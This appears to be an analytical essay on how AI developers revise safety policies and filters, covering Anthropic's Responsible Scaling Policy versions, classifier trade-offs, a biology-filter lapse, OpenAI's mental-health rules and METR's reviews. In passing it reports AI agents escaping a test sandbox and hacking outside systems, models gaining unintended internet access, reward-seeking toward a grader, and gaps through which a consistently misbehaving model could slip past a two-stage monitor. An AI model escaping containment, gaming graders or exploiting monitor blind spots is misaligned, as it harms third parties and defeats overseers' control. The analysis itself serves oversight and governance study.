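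Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still requires delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic must delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and its own measures are worse than theirs. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

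These conditions will rarely hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so a developer is unlikely to have clear evidence of a long lead. Strong evidence about every competitor's safety measures is about as hard to get.

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. To use this exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 made this argument from competition the basis of the policy instead of an exception that Anthropic would have had to invoke.

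### Whether Anthropic's reasons count as learning

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before the trial ended.
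- **The political climate had changed.** Governments were giving priority to competitiveness and growth, so reaching a threshold was unlikely to prompt them to act.
- **A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

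Only the ambiguity of the thresholds is new information about safety, and by itself it is a reason to be stricter, because the safety margin should grow when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic had followed this reasoning before, applying stricter safeguards to models whose status was unclear. Two weeks before version 3.0, it had also said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Despite these reasons to be stricter, Anthropic withdrew its central promise in version 3.0.

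Its other reasons concern what governments and competitors would do. The new policy explicitly attributes the change to a collective action problem, which counts towards normalization of deviance under the timing test.

In normalization of deviance, people stop recognizing a danger sign as a sign of danger. NASA's engineers came to see eroded O-rings as acceptable, whereas Anthropic committed to disclosing when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks its share of the total risk is small. Anthropic's choice is closer to a deliberate trade. Barkett and colleagues contrast normalization with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly weigh what they gain by breaking a safety norm. Anthropic gives a moral reason for its choice, but the choice is still a deliberate calculation. The timing test has no category for such choices, so it would misclassify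 this one as drift. A deliberate concession can also turn into drift later, when new employees inherit the lower standard and assume it is normal.

Whether a pause would reduce risk depends on how competitors would respond. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. If the most careful one pauses and the others continue as before, the total falls from 3% to 2%. Anthropic worries that the less careful developers would then set the pace, while the careful one lost its ability to do safety research. If that raised the risk from each of the other two to 1.6%, the total would be 3.2%, and the pause would have done harm. At 1.2% each, the total would be 2.4%, and the pause would still have been worthwhile. Anthropic gave no estimate of this effect and conceded that the situation had not yet arisen. All three developers can make the same argument,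 and if they all act on it, no one pauses and the total stays at 3%.

Anthropic did restrict its own use of the argument. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to alert the public. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve it.

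GovAI, an AI governance research group, gives a mixed assessment of the revised policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It values the new reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own word. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

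Anthropic hopes its policy will start a "race to the top", in which its good practices spread because competitors want to match them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's lead also pushes others to build superintelligence faster, and that the standard it sets is still far too low. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. If that effect is large, a pause might make competitors less dangerous. In the example, if the risk from each of the other two fell to 0.8%, the total would drop to 1.6%. The disagreement over version 3.0 is therefore partly about whether competitors slow down or speed up when a leading company stops, which nobody has measured.

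### Loosening a promise and loosening a working safeguard

Version 3.0 kept existing safeguards in force, among them the ASL-3 measures against chemical and biological weapons that Anthropic had activated in May 2025. The ASL-3 measures include classifiers, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and security for model weights. Anthropic said it would keep these measures at least as strong over time.

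The revision changed the chance that Anthropic would stop in future. To estimate the resulting harm, an outsider has to ask how often the old promise would have changed a decision. If there was a 30% chance that it would have held back a dangerous model that the new policy lets through, the expected harm from dropping it is 30% of the harm that holding the model back would have prevented. If Anthropic would have used its exception or rewritten the policy anyway, as GovAI's argument suggests, the expected harm is close to zero, but the old policy would have falsely reassured the public for more than two years.

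Restoring a withdrawn promise also differs from restoring a filter, because much of a promise's value depends on people trusting it. Anthropic could quickly restore the old wording, but people would trust it less than they did the first time, because they would have seen the company withdraw it before the hardest parts came due.

The opposite case is harder for outsiders to see, because a developer's policy can stay the same while its staff narrow a classifier or review fewer logs. A study that codes policy texts measures only what developers promise, so it would record no change.

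Anthropic has replaced the hard promise with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with a deadline of 1 January 2027. It compared its automated system with reward programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October. The goal was a good stated condition because it had a date and a comparison group, and it led to a working test of a safeguard even though it was not binding. However, Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. It has also said only that it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because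 it can't reach it.

### Rules that changed shortly before they applied

Along with competitive events, the timeline can usefully show when a rule's trigger was getting close. A rule that places no burden on a company while its trigger is far away starts to constrain it as the trigger approaches, so the company has the strongest motive to weaken the rule just before it applies.

The clearest example is version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025. The standard had exempted Anthropic from protecting its model weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new wording extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later.

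Anthropic's explanation is based on how the harm would occur. The biological danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from many people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and said that the few employees able to steal a model barely affected the risk. Theft hardly mattered for the other danger that the standard covered, an AI system sabotaging research from inside the company.

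The argument's weak point is that an employee who stole the weights could publish them, and then anyone could run the model without safeguards and nobody could recall it. The number of potential thieves therefore matters less than the chance that any of them succeeds. Anthropic also cited no new finding, and it could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. The relaxation may still have been justified, since guarding against skilled insiders is expensive and the risk may have been small. It may not have loosened any working safeguard either. In October 2024, Anthropic had described plans for an insider-threat programme and for requiring several people to authorise access to weights, and the amendment did not cancel those plans. But a reader who knew only the amendment's date would have reason to ask for better evidence than Anthropic gave.

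Version 2.1, from March 2025, fits the same pattern less clearly. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It dropped this promise, saying that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Under the old promise, the ASL-4 tests would probably have been due that spring, because ASL-3 was about to apply. But version 2.1 didn't only loosen the policy, since it also added a new threshold for weapons and split the one for AI research into two levels.

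Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, extended the interval to six months. The company's reason was that the short interval made teams repeat tests when they should have been improving them. Loosening a rule after a breach resembles NASA waiving a requirement that it kept failing to meet, but a delay of three days is hardly a sign of danger. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which is more worrying because weak testing makes a model look safer than it is. Publishing these failures counts in Anthropic's favour, because an organisation that has come to see its lapses as normal would be less likely to list them.

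### Revisions that are hard to classify

The table sets out every revision of Anthropic's policy up to version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the newest on 2 December 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason | Nearby events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Longer interval between tests; a general case for safety in place of fixed tests; new threshold for AI research | Fixed methods became outdated, and frequent tests crowded out better ones | A review had found late and incomplete tests |
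| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests early | Capabilities don't come in neat levels | ASL-3 was about to apply |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | ASL-3 applied eight days later |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Promise to stop withdrawn; Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Ambiguous thresholds, politics, measures infeasible alone | Anthropic had said a research threshold was getting harder to rule out |
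| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clearer research threshold; explicit freedom to pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear | Version 3.0 had come out five weeks earlier |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None in the change log | None obvious |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Closer match to the threat | None obvious |
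| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff guaranteed fully unredacted reports; redactions disclosed | Problems that came up in discussion; secrecy in a growing company | The research threshold was close |

Anthropic did not cite an incident, a dangerous test result, or a particular rival's release as its reason for any of these revisions. Neither of the patterns Barkett and colleagues predict stands out.

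It can even be unclear whether a revision tightens or loosens a policy. Before version 3.3, the threshold for novel weapons covered AI systems that could significantly help an expert team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 changed this to systems that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists in work on weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold is now easier to reach in terms of damage but harder to reach in terms of ability, so two careful coders could reasonably mark the revision in opposite directions.

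The change to the research threshold in version 3.4 has a clearer direction. Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. If capabilities normally grow ninefold a year, on a measure that combines computing power and better methods, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. Suppose other sources of progress weaken and would produce only threefold growth, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened without it. Under version 3.4, this does not count, because overall progress is no faster than before.

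Anthropic explained that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case progress would probably continue at its current speed. This is a sensible reading of the danger, but it means that a company could depend on AI for much of its research without reaching the threshold. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, only a week after the new wording took effect.

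### What Anthropic did when it reached the threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording of Anthropic's securities filings changed. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the November filing, Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on any current model.

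Relying on forecasts makes sense if the measurements arrive late, since a company that waits for proof may act only after the danger has grown. But forecasts give outsiders little to check. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

Under the if-then design, crossing a threshold triggered specific safeguards. Under version 3, the main consequences are plans that Anthropic was already pursuing, such as keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for threats. The policy requires an outside review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, it requires one only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not properly judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board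 or the Trust decide whether a report meets that description. Because the company did not consider its newest released model to have crossed the threshold by itself, it isn't obvious that a Risk Report would trigger a review even now. To its credit, Anthropic has commissioned outside reviews anyway, but outsiders can't count on them because the company is free to skip them unless the Trust asks.

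Anthropic then did more than its policy required. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before any model that advances the frontier can be used to help improve later models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. If competitors are three months apart, six weeks is half the gap, so the delay probably hurt Anthropic's competitive position.

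By the timing test, this looks like learning, since Anthropic tightened its practice within three weeks of concluding that a dangerous threshold had been reached. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that the company had earlier paused some training and evaluations after spotting such actions. But the November delay may also have been motivated by appearances. It became public less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut, while pressure for new AI laws was building, when Anthropic stood to gain from looking careful. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice because of outside pressure. One costly delay is good evidence about the company in November 2026 but weaker evidence about how it will behave next year.

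None of these decisions appeared as a revision of the policy, so the coding study that Barkett and colleagues propose would have missed the clearest evidence of how Anthropic reacts to bad news. Researchers would do better to put pauses, delays and restored safeguards on the same timeline as policy revisions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and both accounted for competition before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework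 of February 2025 presents its measures partly as recommendations for the industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

Barkett and colleagues predict that such provisions will become more entrenched if deviance is being normalized. The provisions have spread, but three companies facing the same competitive problem could have adopted them independently. A written exception is also easier for outsiders to check than an unwritten one. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard after a rival's release, they could ask for the confirmation and the public statement that its framework requires.

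A more basic objection is that the main text of OpenAI's framework may commit the company to very little. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Coggins and colleagues that analyses what the framework requires, permits and encourages. Its title gives the conclusion that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". If this is right, a researcher looking for weakened commitments would find few to track, and would learn more from what OpenAI does under pressure than from the framework's wording.

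OpenAI came under such pressure in the summer of 2026. In July, agents that it was testing for hacking ability escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both developments as its reasons for strengthening safeguards and refers to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

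OpenAI's pause was partial. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but continued with smaller runs and evaluations. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that the company moved resources into safety work. The 2025 framework calls for halting development when a model reaches the Critical level, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached that level, so slowing down was a reasonable response, but it does not prove that the company would halt completely if it were certain.

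This is still better evidence than any wording, because OpenAI gave up time in a close race after bad news about safety. It isn't decisive, because even a drifting developer has little choice but to pause after a break-in at another company. Suppose 90% of learning companies and 50% of drifting ones would pause after such an incident. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so an observer who was 50% confident that a company was learning would become 64% confident after seeing it pause. Slowing Astra because of a test result, before the model had harmed anyone, would have a higher ratio if the incident had not come first.

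### Limits that competitors would share

If companies weaken their promises because stopping alone would put them at a disadvantage, an agreement to stop together would remove that excuse. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal brings back the if-then commitment but applies the condition to all developers at once.

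The limits need a metric, and OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity is an exact number, unlike Anthropic's old thresholds for biological knowledge, so developers could not argue for months about whether a model had reached a limit.

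Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would encourage developers to make models more capable through extra reinforcement learning, which does not aim to improve predictions of text and so could leave perplexity above the limit. The earlier experiments on reward-seeking suggest that this shift could do more harm than good, because OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. The companies would therefore need to combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do, and those tests would bring back some of the ambiguity that Anthropic gave as a reason for dropping its promise.

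## Records of safeguards on deployed AI systems

Developers who publish figures about changes to their filters mostly count false positives, because users notice them and complain. Whether a change was justified depends more on the harmful requests that get through, which are much harder to count.

### Two ways to cut false positives

A safety classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks and flags those above a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A developer with too many false positives can raise the threshold, but the classifier will then flag fewer harmful requests as well as fewer harmless ones. The developer can instead retrain the classifier on clearer rules and better examples to improve its discrimination, meaning its ability to separate the two groups. It can then flag fewer harmless requests without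 missing more harmful ones.

Suppose people send 100 million biology requests, of which 1,000 (one in 100,000) are harmful. Scores for harmful and harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests score 3 points higher on average. At launch, the developer sets a low threshold that flags 20% of harmless requests. It later wants to cut that share by 85%, to 3%.

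| Filter | Gap between the average scores | False positives | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 3 | 20 million | 15 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 3 | 3 million | 132 |
| Somewhat better classifier | 3.5 | 3 million | 53 |
| Much better classifier | 4.04 | 3 million | 15 |

All three changes cut false positives by the same amount. Raising the threshold alone lets through almost nine times as many harmful requests as before, while the much better classifier lets through no more. The somewhat better classifier is the easiest to misjudge, because it does separate harmful from harmless requests better than the launch version. But the developer cut false positives by more than that improvement could offset, so it misses over three times as many harmful requests.

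The number of flagged requests can't show which of the three changes the developer made, because harmful requests are so rare. The launch filter flags about 20 million requests, fewer than 1,000 of them harmful. If it stopped catching harmful requests altogether, the total would fall by less than 0.005%. An announcement that flags have fallen by 85% is therefore equally likely under the best change and the worst. A challenge test of 300 harmful requests would easily distinguish the three changes, since we would expect about 5 misses from the much better classifier, 16 from the somewhat better one and 39 from the old one with a higher threshold.

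### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a deliberately overbroad biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and that company tests found it could significantly help someone trying to build a weapon. Anthropic therefore blocked almost all biology queries. When the classifier fired, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability, to answer instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

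Users were unhappy with the safeguards. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, harmless requests triggered them, some sessions stopped mid-task, and the over-blocking became a running joke.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content the classifier should protect, produced new training data from them and retrained it. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 now answers many more questions about lab results, symptoms and classroom biology. It still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

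Anthropic seems to have used both methods in the example. It says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to the dangerous requests, through a safety margin of requests that were very likely harmless. The new classifier could therefore resemble either of the two better ones in the table.

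The rewritten rules and the retraining are new evidence about the safeguard, but not about the hazard, which Anthropic still considers serious. The company says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The value of that check depends on how often "generally" is, and the announcement doesn't give a false negative rate for either version of the filter. It also doesn't give the number of harmful requests in the test or compare how well the two versions resist jailbreaks. Anthropic has good reason to keep the test requests secret, but a false negative rate would be much less useful to an attacker. If the company thought even that too sensitive, it could have shown the figure to an outside reviewer and published the reviewer's verdict.

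Anthropic runs the filter itself, so it could quickly bring the old one back. But the company would first have to notice a problem, and the announcement doesn't describe any extra monitoring of the newly allowed requests.

Such monitoring would be difficult. A developer could keep the launch filter running silently and inspect the requests that it flags but the current filter does not. In the invented example, there are about 17 million such requests. Even if the developer had merely raised the threshold, only 117 would be harmful, so a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. The developer would have to rank the requests by risk before anyone read them.

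Independent review was limited. Experts inside and outside Anthropic commented on the new rules, but the company doesn't name them or say that any outsider tested the finished classifier or had the power to block it. On conditions stated in advance, Anthropic says it started with a broad filter so that it could refine it while people used the model. This is an intention to loosen the filter rather than a condition for doing so, and almost any narrower version would fulfil it.

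The change was probably justified, although it scores poorly on the four criteria. The best argument for it is that the launch filter caught nearly everything in a whole field of science, including questions that any textbook answers, so Anthropic could allow a great deal without going near weapons while still blocking the most dangerous subjects. The missing false negative rate matters most for requests close to the new boundary.

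Anthropic also faced commercial pressure to loosen its safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists the company's strong biological safeguards among its commercially costly safety measures. He also says there that Anthropic has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. If so, a harmful request that gets past the filter may well come from someone who intends harm.

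In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later document, Mowshowitz argues that if companies could never make rules more lenient, they could never risk adopting strict ones. A developer that expected criticism for every relaxation could launch with a narrower filter, and nobody would see it loosen anything. But he also thinks the bar for changing rules should be much higher than it is now. Reporting the miss rate before and after the change would have been an easy way to meet a higher bar.

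A developer needs information about the person asking to tell a vaccine researcher's request from an identical one sent by an attacker. A new threshold or retraining cannot separate the two. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several other Claude models. This can reduce false positives among researchers without opening the same subjects to everyone, but some of the protection then depends on the vetting.

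Anthropic also changed Fable 5's cybersecurity filter in September 2026. Ordinary use can provide more evidence about a cybersecurity filter than about a biology filter, because break-ins are far more common than attempts to build biological weapons, and their victims often notice. If investigators trace an attack to an account, the developer gets an example of what its filter missed. Comparing counts of confirmed misuse before and after the change could therefore be informative within months. For the biology filter, we would expect a count of zero over the same period whether the new version was good or bad.

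### A filter that nobody decided to switch off

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Anthropic disclosed this on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models' dangers up to 15 July. News coverage mostly led with the report's rating for misalignment. Constantin (2026) argued in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the lapse was more serious.

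About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes in the report that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the lower of its two classes of biological and chemical threat. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. In a footnote, Anthropic writes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a job in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would have been enough.

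A software setting meant only for internal use caused the lapse. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous exchange later without going back to the raw transcripts. The lapse began the same month Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, which were supposed to include controls on who could bypass the classifiers.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

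Sixty-two transcripts is a small number for so much traffic, but the count includes only those that Sonnet 5 recognised. Anthropic warned in its August announcement about the biology filter that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a reviewer is most likely to miss those messages. Anthropic could use the red-teaming exercises to estimate how many Sonnet 5 missed. If its records showed that contractors had produced 420 harmful transcripts in those exercises, Sonnet 5's 378 flags would mean that it caught 90% of them, and the estimate of other high-risk transcripts would rise from 62 to about 69. That estimate would still be too low if real attackers hid their purpose better than the red-teamers did.

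Anthropic had accidentally run its models without the safeguard on a very large scale. If nobody had done harm in 133 million exchanges, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at about one in 44 million. But a contractor who had obtained useful instructions would have kept quiet. Contractors doing paid tasks also differ from the public, and the models they used were older than Fable 5. The record is therefore weak support for running a current model without a filter.

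None of the four criteria applied to the lapse when it happened, because they all test a decision and nobody had decided to relax the safeguard. Nobody cited new evidence or the lack of incidents, no reviewer received a proposal, and there was no point at which to check a condition stated in advance. Anthropic could have turned the classifiers back on at any time, but it didn't know they were off. The lapse doesn't fit Vaughan's account of normalization either. The engineers she describes saw the damage and talked themselves into accepting it, whereas the setting that turned off the classifiers also removed the signs that they were off.

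A routine check that the safeguard was running could have caught the lapse. Each day, a developer can send a harmless test message that the classifier should block through every route to its models, and raise an alarm if any of the messages gets through. It can also check for a lack of false positives, since a working classifier can be expected to produce some. The contractors generated about 400,000 exchanges a day. If the classifier wrongly flagged even one in 100,000, it would have produced about four false positives a day, and the chance of a whole week without any would have been less than one in a trillion.

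The lapse also affected Anthropic's earlier assurances. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off for this traffic. As Mowshowitz notes, the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons retroactively raises February's risk rating from very low to low. However carefully Anthropic reasoned in February, it was wrong about whether a safeguard was running.

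In another lapse, Mowshowitz writes, models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a large retrospective review, prompted by news that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for its openness in the August report. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. Counts of disclosed lapses can mislead outsiders, because a developer that never looks for lapses will have none to report.

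### ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions

OpenAI announced a relaxation of ChatGPT's safeguards before publishing its evidence. During 2025 it had made the chatbot more cautious in conversations that touched on mental health. On 14 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He wrote that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said that verified adults would be able to get erotica starting in December.

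The post contained no measurements. OpenAI published some on 27 October, when it described an update to its GPT-5 model made with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. In a test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

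These figures are real evidence, and more than Anthropic published about missed requests. But the experts who graded the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a different panel might have scored the update differently. OpenAI also chose the test, ran it and reported the result. The figures cover how the model treats people in obvious distress, while the relaxation was for everybody else. To judge the relaxation, an outsider would want to know the false negative rate, which is how often ChatGPT mistakes a vulnerable person for someone without problems and gives them the looser version. The published results don't include that rate.

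OpenAI had set no public condition for lifting the restrictions, so nobody could check whether 91% was good enough. If OpenAI had named a pass mark when it introduced them, outsiders could have checked Altman's announcement against the later figures. OpenAI could easily restore the restrictions for future conversations, but it could not undo any suicide that happened while they were relaxed.

OpenAI delayed the release of erotica from December into 2026, and by late 2026 it had tightened its limits for teenagers. Separate rules for adults and teenagers are another attempt at better discrimination, because they let a company loosen a restriction for adults while keeping it for teenagers, who are at greater risk. Such rules depend on knowing users' ages. OpenAI developed a system that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT, and said it would apply the under-18 rules when in doubt.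 That default sets a low threshold for treating someone as a teenager, which will annoy some adults but let fewer teenagers get the adult version. If the system still mistook 5% of teenagers for adults, 50,000 out of every million would get the adult version, and any loosening of the adult rules would apply to them too.

The tighter limits are modest evidence that OpenAI can reverse direction. They don't show that the October announcement was a mistake, because it may be right to relax a rule for adults and tighten it for teenagers. AI companies were also under heavy public and legal pressure over young users at the time, which would lead even a company with drifting standards to tighten its limits.

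### METR's review of the August risk report

In its August report, Anthropic also assessed misalignment in high-stakes settings, the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against what people want. It rated this risk low, up from very low in February. According to Mowshowitz, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

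Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

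Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

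The doubt about Anthropic's methods makes the rating much less reassuring. Suppose these methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time if the risk was low, and 70% of the time if it was higher. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4, and an observer who began at even odds would be only 58% confident that the risk was low after seeing a "low" rating. METR bases its own judgement on the limits of what the models can do, which is a separate and better argument.

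Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning towards a goal without revealing it in their written reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that this claim is based on evaluations, which a model with such capabilities might recognise. He adds that Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

His account shows how hard the monitoring is to judge from outside. AI systems check much of what Anthropic's models do inside the company. A second stage filters out common false positives, and people read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the true positives.

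A second stage that discards most of the truly alarming actions can still help people find far more of them, because human attention is the scarcest resource. Suppose the first stage flags 10,000 actions a week, of which 20 are truly alarming. If people read 50 at random, they will find about one alarming action every ten weeks. Now suppose the second stage discards 12 of the 20 and keeps one in 185 of the rest, which leaves 8 alarming actions among 62. People who read 50 of those will find about six a week. The danger is that the 12 discarded actions might share a pattern, in which case no person would ever see the actions of a model that always misbehaved in that way. A METR employee who attacked the monitoring found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

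For anyone deciding whether to loosen a safeguard, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, the finding no longer applies once more capable models arrive. It also doesn't support reducing the monitoring, because METR did not find that the monitoring was keeping the risk low and doubted that it would show the risk rising. A company that quoted only METR's agreement could easily make the review sound like approval for a relaxation that METR never considered.

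### How much an outside reviewer adds

METR's agreement is more informative because it has disagreed with Anthropic before. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support the company's February claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research.

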